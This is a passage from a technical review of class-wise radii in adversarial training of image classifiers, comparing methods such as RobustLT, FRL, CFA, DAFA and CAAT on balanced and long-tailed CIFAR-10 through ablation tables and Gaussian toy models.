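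All of these runs combine unequal radii with a warm-up. Training on weaker attacks for most of a run tends to raise natural accuracy by itself, so that 5.6-point gain more likely comes from the warm-up than from the unequal radii. A run with the warm-up and a single radius would separate the two effects, but Zhang and colleagues report only the combination for plain adversarial training and AWP.

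They did vary α and β separately on a stronger base method, whose loss already corrects for class counts. On CIFAR-10 they tried values of α from 0 to 0.6 at several lengths of warm-up:

- Raising α increased robust accuracy up to a point and then reduced it. At α = 0.6 the formula gives planes 3.2/255 and trucks 17.8/255.
- Raising β to 0.8 improved both natural and robust accuracy. Still longer warm-ups kept natural accuracy high but cost robustness.
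- Combining unequal radii with a warm-up could improve natural and robust accuracy together. A smaller network showed the same pattern with smaller gains.

The sweep is reasonable evidence that each component has an effect on that base method. Plain adversarial training would need a separate test, because a loss that ignores class counts leaves more imbalance for the radii to correct. Zhang and colleagues also used these curves to choose their settings. They picked β for the best robust accuracy at α = 0.5, then picked α for their preferred balance between natural and robust accuracy. They mention no separate validation set, so the reported gains may be slightly too high.

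The other evidence comes from two-dimensional maps of the network's outputs on attacked images. With unequal radii, attacked images of the rare classes spread out more. With the warm-up, attacked images from checkpoints ten epochs apart overlap more. Both results are nearly inevitable, since larger perturbations scatter images and smaller ones keep them near the clean originals, and neither shows that the scatter or the overlap causes the improvement in robustness.

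### What class counts leave out

Zhang and colleagues list known class frequencies as an assumption of their method, which is a mild one for labelled training data. The radii depend on nothing else, and this is a more serious restriction. In the CIFAR-10 table, ships get 12.5/255 and cats 9.8/255, although cats are far harder to defend than ships on balanced data. Reversing the class order when building the long-tailed set would give trucks 5.6/255 and planes 12.9/255, regardless of how hard either class is to defend. Zhao and colleagues use class counts only to initialize their method, then correct its attacks according to the model's errors under attack.

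## How can radii be set from the model's own errors?

An error-driven rule attacks the model during training, records how well it handles each class, and adjusts the radii accordingly, without relying on class counts. Four well-known methods of this kind, dating from 2020 to 2024, are Fair Robust Learning (FRL), CFA, DAFA and CAAT. FRL, CFA and DAFA were designed to protect the hardest class in balanced data, while CAAT was also meant for imbalanced data and wrong labels. Newer training recipes have changed the baselines since these methods' accuracies were reported. All four methods also change something besides the radius, so the most useful numbers often come from ablations, which add or remove one component at a time.

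### FRL: enlarge the radius until the gap closes

Xu and colleagues limit how far any class may fall behind. In FRL, the natural error of a class may exceed the average by at most τ₁, and its boundary error (the share of images that the model gets right until an attack) may exceed the average by at most τ₂. They set both limits to 5 or 7 percentage points. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start from a network that has already been through adversarial training.
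2. Measure both errors for every class on a validation set of 300 images per class, with attacks at the test radius.
3. Adjust the loss weights or the radii of the classes according to how far they are from the limits.
4. Train the network further with the new settings and return to step 2.

The version that changes loss weights is called Reweight. The version called Remargin changes the radius in response to boundary errors:

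ε_i ← ε_i · exp( α · (boundary error of class i − τ₂) )

As printed, this formula compares τ₂ with the class's whole boundary error rather than its excess over the average. It would therefore enlarge the radius of every class with a boundary error above 5%, including cars, the most robust class, at 28%. The constraint suggests that Xu and colleagues meant the excess. If so, a class 15 points above the average would gain only about 0.5% in radius per round with α = 0.05, the rate they give for their updates. They cap all radii at 16/255 to protect natural accuracy.

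Remargin was added because changing the weights alone did not improve robustness enough. In one test, raising the weight on the deer class's boundary error to as much as 4.5 times that of the other classes reduced boundary error but increased natural error, so the class gained little robustness overall. Training on deer at up to 2.5 times the usual radius lowered boundary error without raising natural error.

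The table gives robust accuracies under PGD at 8/255, with limits of 5 points. SVHN is a set of photographs of house-number digits.

| Method | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, worst class | SVHN, average | SVHN, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 43.6% | 17.3% | 53.6% | 26.3% |
| TRADES, coefficient 6 | 50.7% | 22.4% | 56.9% | 23.4% |
| FRL, weights only | 42.4% | 26.7% | 53.9% | 30.3% |
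| FRL, radii only | 48.1% | 24.5% | 51.1% | 33.0% |
| FRL, both | 47.3% | 30.5% | 56.1% | 36.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the radii alone improve the worst class by 7 points over plain training but by only 2 over TRADES, whose average is higher. TRADES is arguably the fairer baseline because FRL's loss has the same two parts. The radii-only version also beats plain training by 4.5 points on average, which suggests that part of its gain comes from larger radii overall. A run with the same larger radius for every class would have tested this.

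### CFA: scale the radius with training accuracy

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CFA*, set the radius afresh after every epoch. If r_c is the share of class c's training images that the model classified correctly under the training attack, the next radius is

ε_c = (λ₁ + r_c) · ε

For plain adversarial training λ₁ is 0.5, so a class with 30% accuracy gets a radius of 6.4/255 and a class with 70% gets 9.6/255. Hard classes get smaller radii, the reverse of FRL. Wei and colleagues chose this direction after finding that hard classes did worse with a common radius above 8/255, at least at the checkpoints with the best overall robustness.

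With TRADES as the base method, CFA also adapts the coefficient of the robustness penalty in the same way, β_c = (λ₂ + r_c)·β, and divides each example's loss by 1 + β_c. With β = 6 and λ₂ = 0.5, the clean-image loss has a weight of 17% for a class with r_c = 30% and 12% for a class with r_c = 70%, so training puts more emphasis on natural accuracy for hard classes.

The remaining component deals with large swings in worst-class accuracy. Wei and colleagues often saw it change by nearly 10 points between neighbouring epochs while the average changed by less than one. In one run, average robust accuracy fell from 53.2% at epoch 108 to 52.6% at epoch 110, while worst-class accuracy rose from 23.5% to 28.1%. CFA smooths out such swings with a common technique, keeping a running average of the network's weights, but leaves out any epoch in which the worst class scores below 20% on a validation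 set.

These are the results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Plain, average | Plain, worst class | TRADES, average | TRADES, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base method alone | 46.7% | 20.1% | 48.3% | 21.7% |
| With class-specific radii only | 47.6% | 22.8% | 48.4% | 22.5% |
| With ordinary weight averaging only | 49.6% | 21.3% | 49.7% | 24.2% |
| With all of CFA | 50.1% | 24.4% | 50.1% | 26.5% |

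The radii add 2.7 points to the worst class with plain training and 0.8 with TRADES. The baselines' standard deviations are 1.3 and 0.5 points, so the effect with TRADES is hard to tell from noise.

*DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) again tested CFA's components separately, using TRADES. Under adaptive auto attack, another strong evaluation attack, worst-class accuracy was 20.4% for TRADES alone, 22.2% with ordinary weight averaging and 23.2% after adding CFA's radii and coefficients. Replacing ordinary averaging with CFA's selective averaging raised it to 27.6%. Most of CFA's gain in this test therefore came from leaving bad epochs out of the average, and little came from the class-specific settings.

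### DAFA: move radius between similar classes

FRL and CFA treat each class separately. Lee and colleagues observed that a class is hard partly because of its neighbours. With the same cat images, cats were the hardest of five classes when the other four were animals and the easiest when they were vehicles. DAFA therefore gives a hard class more radius and loss weight, taken mainly from the classes the model confuses it with.

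Let p_i(j) be the average probability that the model gives to class j on attacked images of class i. A low p_i(i) means that class i is hard. Every class starts with a factor W_i of 1. For each pair in which i is the harder class, DAFA makes one transfer:

W_i ← W_i + λ · p_i(j) · p_j(j)

W_j ← W_j − λ · p_i(j) · p_j(j)

The transfer is large if the model often mistakes i for j and if j is easy enough to spare something.

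Suppose that there are three classes, λ = 1, and the model gives these average probabilities:

| True class | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Truck | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Cats are harder than dogs, so dogs give them 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. Trucks give cats 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 and also give dogs 0.09. With ε = 8/255, and treating the diagonal entries as robust accuracies for comparison with CFA, the results are:

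| Class | DAFA factor W | DAFA radius (× 1/255) | CFA radius, λ₁ = 0.5 (× 1/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 + 0.30 + 0.09 = 1.39 | 11.1 | 7.2 |
| Dog | 1 − 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.79 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Truck | 1 − 0.09 − 0.09 = 0.82 | 6.6 | 11.2 |

Dogs get the smallest DAFA radius, even though trucks are far easier to classify, because dogs are the class the model confuses with cats. Each transfer adds to one class's factor exactly what it subtracts from the other's, so the factors average 1 and the unweighted average of the radii stays at ε, unless a factor falls so low that DAFA must clip it to keep it positive. In the linear model, that average determines the direction of the boundary.

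DAFA uses the factor twice, in a modified TRADES loss:

W_y · (loss on the clean image) + β · (penalty for perturbations up to W_y·ε)

Lee and colleagues compute the factors once, after 70 of 110 epochs, and keep them for the rest of training. On CIFAR-10, under adaptive auto attack, DAFA raised worst-class robust accuracy from 21.3% to 30.5% and lowered the average from 49.8% to 49.1%. On STL-10, a data set with only 500 training images per class, the worst class rose from 7.7% to 10.7% and the average fell from 31.4% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-100, the worst class rose from 1.3% to 2.3%, or one more correctly classified image out of 100.

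Their ablation separates the two uses of the factor. The figures are worst-class robust accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Base method and network | Base | Radii only | Loss weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, ResNet-18 | 21.3% | 23.6% | 28.1% | 30.5% |
| TRADES, wide residual network | 26.2% | 28.8% | 30.3% | 34.2% |
| Plain, ResNet-18 | 18.3% | 15.2% | 25.5% | 21.8% |

With TRADES, the radii add between 2 and 4 points, with or without the loss weights. With the smaller network, the weights add three times as much as the radii. With plain adversarial training, the radii make results worse in both comparisons, and using them without the weights lowers the worst class's natural accuracy from 64.6% to 54.9%.

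Lee and colleagues suggest that the clean images make the difference, since TRADES trains on both clean and attacked images while plain adversarial training uses only attacked ones. If the hard class has several neighbouring classes, training without clean images may let one of them take over the region around the hard class's clean images. To test this, they trained on random points between each clean image and its attacked version. DAFA's radii then raised worst-class accuracy from 14.5% to 16.4%. This is only modest support, because the standard deviations were above one point and there were only three runs.

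Measuring confusion by the similarity of the network's internal features instead of by probabilities lowered the worst-class result only slightly, from 30.5% to 29.6%. Raising λ from 1 to 1.5 gave 32.0%, but raising it to 2 gave 29.3% and a lower average.

### CAAT: make some examples easier

Zhou and colleagues go further and let the perturbation change direction. An anti-adversarial perturbation stays within the radius like an ordinary attack, but *lowers* the loss:

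x_anti = x + argmin over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)

An anti-adversarial perturbation moves a training example away from the boundary, which corresponds to a negative radius in the linear model. It can reduce a mislabelled image's influence on training by making the image easy to fit, whereas an ordinary attack would make the wrong label even more influential.

CAAT computes both perturbed versions of every image. A small second network, the weighting network, then chooses weights α and β for them, which add up to 1. Its inputs are six features of the example: its loss, its margin, the size of its loss gradient, the uncertainty of the model's prediction, the frequency of its class and the average loss of its class. The loss for the example is

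α · (TRADES loss with the adversarial version) + β · (ordinary loss on the anti-adversarial version)

Nobody knows the right weights in advance, so CAAT learns them by meta-learning, which here means training one network according to how well it helps to train another. Each training step has three parts:

1. Take a provisional training step with the classifier, keeping track of how the result depends on the weighting network.
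2. Measure the provisional classifier's loss on a separate "meta" set of 300 correctly labelled images per class, and adjust the weighting network to lower it.
3. Take the real training step with the new weights.

A formula sets the size of the perturbation. One version of CAAT uses FRL's Remargin rule for each class. The other gives each example its own bound,

ε_x = (α·g_adv + β·g_anti + 0.9) · ε

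where g_adv and g_anti are normalised sizes of the loss gradient at the two perturbed versions. Meta-learning thus affects the bound only through α and β.

On balanced CIFAR-10, under ten-step PGD at 8/255, the Remargin version had an average robust accuracy of 70.7% and a worst-class accuracy of 55.6%, compared with 71.4% and 51.9% for the version with individual bounds. On long-tailed CIFAR-10 at K = 10, CAAT averaged about 70%, compared with 52.6% for TRADES and 47.7% for FRL. The weighting network gave adversarial versions the most weight in the tail classes and the least in the most common class, which is the same ordering as a rule based on class counts.

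An ablation on balanced CIFAR-10 separates the directions from the radii:

| Directions | Radii | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | Equal | 84.0% | 42.4% |
| Adversarial only | Varied | 83.9% | 48.1% |
| Both | Equal | 85.1% | 71.3% |
| Both | Varied | 86.1% | 70.7% |

Varying the radii adds nearly 6 points of robust accuracy when all perturbations are adversarial, but adds nothing once both directions are available. Almost all of the gain comes from the directions.

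That gain is so large that it needs a stronger test than ten-step PGD, which can make a model look more robust than it is. No other method in this section averages much above 51% on CIFAR-10. The baselines are also odd, because TRADES appears more robust with less data or worse labels. Its robust accuracy is 50.7% with balanced data, 52.6% with the long-tailed set, which has 60% fewer images, and 62.6% when a fifth of the labels are wrong. Zhou and colleagues copied the balanced figure from the FRL paper and ran the other experiments themselves, so their attack may have been weaker than FRL's. Until someone tests CAAT with AutoAttack, its main results are poor evidence for anti-adversarial training.

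### The methods side by side

Lee and colleagues compared several methods, including BAT and WAT, on balanced CIFAR-10, all with TRADES as the base and under the same attack. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) describes BAT as adjusting the attack strength for each class to produce examples near the decision boundary. WAT changes each class's loss weight according to its error on a validation set.

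| Method | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| FRL | 44.7% | 25.8% |
| CFA | 50.8% | 27.6% |
| BAT | 45.9% | 17.8% |
| WAT | 46.3% | 28.6% |
| DAFA | 49.1% | 30.5% |

Each method used its own training schedule, and only CFA used weight averaging. With ordinary weight averaging, DAFA reached 50.6% on average and 30.0% for the worst class, so it still leads on the worst class without losing much on the average. FRL's average is 5 points below TRADES's, a larger loss than the FRL paper suggests.

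Zhao and colleagues tested CFA and DAFA on long-tailed CIFAR-10 at K = 50, with a residual network and twenty-step PGD, next to the count-based RobustLT:

| Added method | Plain, overall | Plain, tail | TRADES, overall | TRADES, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 13.2% | 30.1% | 16.7% |
| CFA | 29.8% | 16.3% | 30.5% | 16.4% |
| DAFA | 30.5% | 21.3% | 31.5% | 21.9% |
| RobustLT | 30.9% | 18.6% | 31.4% | 18.6% |

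DAFA has the best tail accuracy with both base methods, although Zhang and colleagues are right that such fairness methods mainly address differences in difficulty between classes on balanced data. With TRADES, the figures imply that DAFA lowered robust accuracy on planes and cars from 84% to 70%, while CFA raised it to 87%. So DAFA shifted robustness from common to rare classes, and CFA slightly increased the common classes' advantage. The table doesn't separate the effect of DAFA's radii from that of its loss weights, and on balanced data the weights accounted for most of the effect.

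The results have no error bars, and the tail accuracy of RobustLT with AWP was 27.1% on one residual network but 18.1% on a close variant. A difference of two or three points in the table may therefore mean little.

### What the measurements cost

The amount of extra computation varies a lot:

- CFA takes the accuracies for its radii from attacks that training performs anyway. Its selective averaging also attacks a validation set of 2% of the images after every epoch.
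- DAFA reuses the model's outputs on attacked training images and computes its factors once, so it adds almost nothing.
- FRL attacks 3,000 validation images in each round on CIFAR-10. The larger cost is that it needs a fully trained robust network to start from.
- CAAT searches for two perturbations per image instead of one, and needs the provisional step and the meta-learning step on top.

A more serious problem is that rare classes have few images to spare for validation. FRL's 300 images per class are easy to set aside when every class has 5,000, but in long-tailed CIFAR-10 at K = 50, three classes have fewer than 300 images in total. CFA's 2% would be two of the 100 trucks, so measured accuracy on trucks could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Whether it met a 20% threshold would depend on the model getting at least one truck right. CAAT's meta set needs 300 correctly labelled images of each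 class, even if the training set has fewer. Adding those images to the training data would probably be a better use of them.

Accuracy estimates are noisy even with a full validation set. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.6 points for 30% on 300 images and 4 points for 20% on 100 images. In CFA's formula, an error of 5 points in r_c changes the radius by only 0.4/255. CFA's threshold for weight averaging is more sensitive to noise, since a small error can decide whether an epoch's weights are included in the average.

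Measuring accuracy on training images avoids the need for a validation set but can introduce bias. If a network memorises its 100 training images of trucks, it classifies them accurately but fails on new ones. CFA would then treat trucks as an easy class, and DAFA would shrink their radius. Neither method was designed for this case. DAFA's good tail results suggest that the network had not memorised much when DAFA computed its factors, but it might memorise more with a longer run or a smaller class.

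### Feedback between the radius and the errors

When a rule updates the radius repeatedly, each new radius changes the errors that determine the next one. In CFA, this feedback is self-correcting, because a smaller radius weakens the training attack, which raises the class's measured accuracy and therefore its next radius. Suppose a hard class has a training accuracy of 70% minus 5 points for each 1/255 of radius, and the model adjusts within one epoch. With λ₁ = 0.5, the class's radius goes from 8 to 6.4, 7.0 and 6.8, and settles at about 6.9 (all in units of 1/255). The radius would swing more and more widely only if accuracy fell by more than 12.5 points for each 1/255. But CFA measures each class at its own radius, so part of the rise in accuracy reflects the weaker attack, and the class may be no more robust at the test radius.

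FRL measures every class at the more relevant radius, the one used at test time, but its loop is stable only if a larger radius lowers the error. If a larger radius raises it, the rule enlarges the radius further. This can happen in the linear model, for example in the four-coordinate case with K = 10 and a radius of 0.5. There, a rule that enlarges the radius as long as the minority's boundary error is above the average would continue until it reached the cap. At FRL's cap, which is twice the original radius, the minority's error under attack has risen from 56% to 79%.

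DAFA never updates its factors, so it avoids runaway feedback. But it also has no way to correct radii that do harm, as they did when they lowered worst-class accuracy under plain adversarial training.

### More recent uses of the model's errors

Several newer methods measure errors class by class but use them to change something other than the radius. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) trains against the least favourable mix of classes, using a closed formula for the class weights in that mix. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) changes the soft labels, the class probabilities that a teacher network passes to a student.

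Zhao and colleagues set the radii from class counts, using RobustLT's formula, and use the model's errors for everything else. Every ten epochs, they attack a subset of the training images and give each class a score that rises with its error rate and with how far its accuracy falls below the average. The score sets the class's loss weight and the strength of its robustness penalty. A further penalty pushes each class away from up to three classes that the model often mistakes it for, and more strongly from common classes and those with similar features.

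Because the measurements are noisy for tail classes, Zhao and colleagues use a moving average of the scores and cap the weights. The average smooths out swings between epochs, but if the same few images are used each time, it can't correct for their being unrepresentative. In their ablation on long-tailed CIFAR-10, the full method had a tail robust accuracy of 27.1%, and removing either the error-driven loss weights or the error-driven penalty strengths lowered it to 25.0%. The radii were the same in all of these runs, so error measurements can help rare classes without changing any radius.

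## Should a rare or hard class get a larger or a smaller radius?

RobustLT, FRL and DAFA train rare or hard classes at larger radii, while CFA trains hard classes at smaller ones. On long-tailed data, these rules can give very different radii. If a network withstands the training attack on 80% of planes and 10% of trucks, CFA's formula gives planes a radius of 10.4/255 and trucks 4.8/255, while RobustLT gives planes 5.6/255 and trucks 12.9/255. A toy model and an experiment support each approach, but the two experiments vary different factors.

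### The case for smaller radii

Wei and colleagues start from a model with two equally common classes. Each input has one robust feature, x₁, which is always +1 or −1 and matches the label y with probability p_y. The attacker can't flip it. The other d features are Gaussian with a small mean ηy and variance σ², so an attack can easily reverse their means. The hard class is the one whose robust feature is less reliable. The classifier is

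sign( x₁ + (x₂ + … + x_{d+1})/w )

and training only has to choose w, the weight of the robust feature relative to each of the others. If both classes share a training radius ε < η, the best choice is

w = σ² ln( p/(2 − p) ) / (2(η − ε))

where p is the sum of the two classes' p_y. A larger radius therefore makes the classifier rely more on the robust feature. With the values that Wei and colleagues use for illustration (d = 1, η = 0.4, σ² = 0.6, and a robust feature that is right 85% of the time for the easy class and 70% for the hard one), the formulas give these accuracies, with a test radius of 0.8:

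| Shared training radius | Natural, easy class | Natural, hard class | Robust, easy class | Robust, hard class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 74.4% | 64.6% | 53.9% |
| 0.2 | 85.3% | 70.8% | 82.5% | 67.9% |
| 0.3 | 85.0% | 70.0% | 85.0% | 70.0% |

With a larger radius, the hard class loses natural accuracy, and its robust accuracy rises less than the easy class's. Wei and colleagues prove that in this model a larger radius always raises the robust accuracy of both classes, so the model gives no reason to expect the hard class to become less robust.

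Their experiment found that a larger training radius can make hard classes less robust. They trained eight networks on balanced CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training, at radii from 2/255 to 16/255, and attacked all of them with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Around the epochs with the best overall robustness (101 to 120 of 200), the easy classes kept becoming more robust as the training radius grew, but the hard classes, especially birds, cats and deer, became less robust once the radius passed 8/255. In the last 20 epochs, every class was more robust with a larger radius.

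Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. On their account, a large radius mainly limits this late decline and doesn't raise the peak. They suggest that this is how FRL helps hard classes, and their own AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 fit the suggestion:

| Method | Best checkpoint, average | Best checkpoint, worst class | Last checkpoint, average | Last checkpoint, worst class |
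|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with weight averaging | 49.7% | 24.2% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| TRADES with CFA | 50.1% | 26.5% | 49.3% | 21.5% |
| FRL with weight averaging | 46.1% | 25.6% | 44.9% | 24.5% |

FRL's lead over TRADES on the worst class grows from 1.4 points at the best checkpoint to 3.8 at the last, where FRL is also 3 points ahead of CFA. FRL also changes the loss weights and starts from a trained network, so its radii may not be the reason. It makes sense to prefer the best checkpoint when there are enough validation images to find it. With only 100 trucks, it's harder to tell when accuracy on trucks has peaked.

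*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) proposes a reason why a large radius would limit overfitting. In this account, networks first learn features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, then drop them because a wheel also raises the score of the wrong class. With a very large radius, the network learns fewer shared features, so it has fewer to lose. In the paper's measurements, robust accuracy fell from 47.8% at the best checkpoint to 42.5% at the last with a radius of 8/255, and from 31.3% to 28.1% with 16/255. The second drop is smaller in points, but both are about a tenth of the best-checkpoint accuracy, so these figures are weak evidence for milder overfitting. The 2023 sweep is better evidence because it used one test radius throughout.

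The 2025 paper also contains a toy model that, unlike the 2023 one, can produce the drop in robustness. It has three classes, features specific to one class, and features shared by two. Above a certain training radius, the classifier gives no weight to the shared features, although some weight would make it more robust. But the three classes are interchangeable, so the model can't explain why birds, cats and deer lose robustness and cars don't.

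### The case for larger radii

Lee and colleagues used TRADES to train classifiers to tell birds from cats in CIFAR-10. They gave the two classes equal radii in one classifier and unequal radii in the others, then attacked all of them at 6/255. The two classes did about equally well when their radii were equal, but when the radii differed, the class with the larger radius had higher natural and robust accuracy. Plain adversarial training gave the same result.

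They explain this in their appendix with two equally common Gaussian classes of equal spread. The sentence stating the theorem is backwards, because it gives the class with the larger radius the higher natural error. The inequality below it and the proof both show that this class has the lower natural error.

Their result is the intercept formula for unequal radii with K = 1. The ln K term is then zero, so only the shift of the midpoint remains, which gives more room to the class with the larger radius. In the 16-feature example, if both classes have an error of 0.135% at a test radius of 0.25, training one at 0.3 and the other at 0.2 changes their errors to 0.07% and 0.26%. The mean error rises because equal radii are already the best choice when the classes are equally common and equally spread out. The theorem shows which way the boundary moves, but neither of its classes is rare or hard.

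### One shared radius or two separate ones

Wei and colleagues' sweep changes the radius of all classes together, whereas the bird–cat experiment changes the radius of one class relative to another. The first change can hurt a hard class and the second can help it, as happens in Xu and colleagues' Gaussian model, where the hard class has the larger standard deviation.

Take the 16-feature example with equally common classes. Let the easy class have σ = 1 and the hard class σ = 2. All features have the same mean, so the weights stay the same and training only moves the boundary. It puts the boundary where the two attacked classes have equal density. Under a test attack of radius 0.25, the errors are:

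| Easy class's training radius | Hard class's training radius | Easy class's error | Hard class's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.3% | 5.1% |

Doubling both radii makes the hard class less robust and the easy class more robust, the pattern Wei and colleagues saw at the best checkpoints. Doubling only the hard class's radius makes it more robust. The hard class trains at 0.50 in both cases, so the difference comes from the radius of the easy class on the other side of the boundary. The last row changes the radii in the same direction as CFA and is the worst of the four for the hard class.

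So although cats do worse in the sweep when every class trains at 12/255, it doesn't follow that cats should train at a smaller radius than other classes. Results for deer come close to testing this directly in real networks. Deer were among the classes that lost robustness in the sweep when the shared radius passed 8/255, but they became more robust when Xu and colleagues enlarged the radius for deer alone, up to 2.5 times. However, the two experiments used different training procedures, and Wei and colleagues could reply that the larger radius only reduced overfitting on deer.

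CFA's toy model can't represent this effect because its classifier has no intercept. Any pair of radii only selects a value of w, and Wei and colleagues prove that the hard class has the lower accuracy, both natural and robust, at every w. Adding an intercept would make it possible to equalise the two classes. What the toy model does represent is the other effect of a radius, the change in which features the classifier uses. In a linear classifier with an intercept, the average of the two radii determines the features, and the difference between the radii shifts the boundary. (If one class is rarer or more spread out, raising both radii also shifts the boundary towards it, as in the second row of the table.)

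With more than two classes, a class's radius can be larger than one neighbour's and smaller than another's. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with three Gaussians on a line. Suppose the middle class is at 0, its near neighbour at 2 and its far neighbour at −4, all with σ = 1 and with boundaries halfway between the means. Moving the near boundary outwards by 0.2 lowers the middle class's error by 4.4 percentage points and raises the near neighbour's by 5.3. Moving the far boundary outwards by the same amount lowers the middle class's error by 0.9 points and raises the far neighbour's by 1.3. For each point the middle class gains, the neighbour's error therefore rises less at the near boundary. Moving the far boundary can also lower the middle class's error by at most 2.3 points in total. A rule that compares each class with the average of all the others, as FRL's does, doesn't account for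 this difference between neighbours.

### What this leaves unexplained

In plain adversarial training on all ten balanced classes, CFA's smaller radii for hard classes raised worst-class robust accuracy by 2.7 points, and DAFA's larger radii lowered it by 3. The distinction between shared and separate radii doesn't explain these results. If only the relative radii mattered, and they worked as in the Gaussian example, both effects should have been reversed.

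A change in the average radius probably can't explain CFA's gain. The parameter λ₁ adds the same amount to every class's radius, and Wei and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 0.7, which vary each radius by up to 3.2/255. Average and worst-class robustness both improved at every value, which suggests that the gain came from the differences in radius between classes.

Part of the answer may be that, in the Gaussian model, a larger radius helps a class only while the classifier gets more than half of its attacked training examples right. Xu and colleagues' network misclassified 83% of cats under attack at 8/255, so cats may be well past that point. If so, a larger radius would make the network misclassify more cats under attack, and a smaller one would let it get some of them right. TRADES also trains on clean images, most of which the network gets right even for cats, and these might keep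 the decision boundary in place. Lee and colleagues' explanation for the failure of DAFA's radii also depends on the absence of clean images from training.

With TRADES, the evidence leans towards larger radii. DAFA's radii added 2.3 points to the worst class's accuracy, while CFA's added 0.8, which is within the noise. So the better direction for a hard class may depend on whether the loss includes clean images. But that can't fully explain the results, because plain adversarial training with RobustLT improved the tail classes, where robust accuracy was below 20%. The reason might be RobustLT's long warm-up, which uses weak attacks for most of training.

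The linear models don't have separate best and last checkpoints, so they also can't explain why the effect of a large shared radius reverses late in training. This matters for rare classes because a network can memorise them more easily. If larger radii mainly limit overfitting, a rare class might need one for that reason, which is unrelated to the position of the boundary.

### The comparison on long-tailed CIFAR-10

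Zhao and colleagues tested rules on long-tailed CIFAR-10 that change the radius in opposite directions, some giving rare or hard classes a larger radius and others a smaller one. The figures here are robust accuracies for their residual network with plain adversarial training. The column for planes and cars is calculated from the overall and tail figures.

| Added method | Radius for rare classes | Tail | Planes and cars | Gap |
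|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same | 13.19% | 79% | 65 points |
| CFA | Usually smaller | 16.31% | 84% | 67 points |
| RobustLT | Larger | 18.60% | 80% | 61 points |
| DAFA | Larger | 21.26% | 68% | 46 points |

Both methods that enlarge the radii of rare classes did better on the tail than CFA. But each method brings other changes with it:

- DAFA also gives rare classes a larger loss weight. With plain training on balanced data, the weights helped the worst class and the radii hurt it, so DAFA's lead on the tail could have come from the weights, in spite of the radii.
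- RobustLT adds the warm-up, and its radii have a plain average of about 10/255 instead of 8/255.
- CFA normally includes selective weight averaging, but a network with a tail accuracy of 13% would seldom reach its 20% threshold for the worst class. Zhao and colleagues' summary of CFA covers its radii and coefficients and doesn't mention weight averaging, so it is unclear what their run included.

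CFA's 3-point gain on the tail is hard to reconcile with the Gaussian account, in which smaller radii for rare classes should have made them less robust. But the rare classes may not have had smaller radii, since CFA's formula gives a large radius to any class whose training images the network has memorised.

The two directions gave similar results on other data. Zhang and colleagues tested the same methods with plain adversarial training on long-tailed CIFAR-100, over three random draws of the training set. Tail robust accuracy was 15.41% ± 0.12 with CFA and 15.23% ± 0.35 with DAFA.

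### An experiment that would test the direction

A clean test would change nothing except the direction. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, one could fix the radii in advance, spacing them evenly from the most common class to the rarest, and then reverse them:

| Run | Planes (× 1/255) | Trucks (× 1/255) | Average over classes | Average over images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger for rare classes | 5 | 11 | 8 | 6.1 |
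| Equal | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Smaller for rare classes | 11 | 5 | 8 | 9.9 |

All runs would need the same loss weights, warm-up and weight averaging, with PGD steps proportional to each class's radius. The runs can't match in average radius over both images and classes, because planes and cars make up most of the data. Two more runs with equal radii for all classes, one at 6.1/255 and one at 9.9/255, would show how much the difference in average radius matters. RobustLT's published sweep can't replace this test because its α is never negative, so rare classes never get the smaller radii.

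The runs should cover plain adversarial training and TRADES, with several random seeds, and report each class's accuracy at 8/255 for the best and last checkpoints. To separate rarity from difficulty, one could repeat them with cats as the rarest class and then with ships. If larger radii helped ships but not cats, rare classes and hard classes would need different rules.

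## Do unequal radii still help when the loss corrects for class counts?

Most methods for long-tailed adversarial training use the same radius for every class and correct the loss for class counts. In the linear model, unequal radii and count correction both move the intercept, so unequal radii should add little once the loss is corrected. Yet on CIFAR-10, RobustLT improves count-corrected methods more than it improves plain adversarial training. It is less clear how much of that improvement comes from the unequal radii.

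### Balanced softmax

A network gives each class i a score zᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The most common count-corrected loss, balanced softmax, also multiplies each class's term by a power of its number of training images, nᵢ:

L = −ln( n_y^τ · exp(z_y) / Σᵢ nᵢ^τ · exp(zᵢ) )

This is the ordinary loss with τ ln nᵢ added to each class's score during training, where τ = 1 is the full correction. At test time, the network predicts the class with the highest unadjusted score.

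Suppose that planes outnumber trucks 50 to 1, τ = 1, and a picture of a truck gets equal scores for both classes. The training loss then assigns "plane" 50 times the probability of "truck", so the truck score must be higher by ln 50, about 3.9, to make the two probabilities equal. This adjustment is not applied at test time, but the higher truck score learned in training remains.

To see why this acts as an intercept shift, note that training with τ = 1 pushes zᵢ + ln nᵢ towards the log-probability of class i given the image x, up to a constant that is the same for all classes. By Bayes' rule, that log-probability is ln p(x | i) + ln nᵢ, up to another such constant. The counts cancel, and zᵢ measures only how well the image fits class i. In the two-class Gaussian model with a single radius, the ordinary loss leads to

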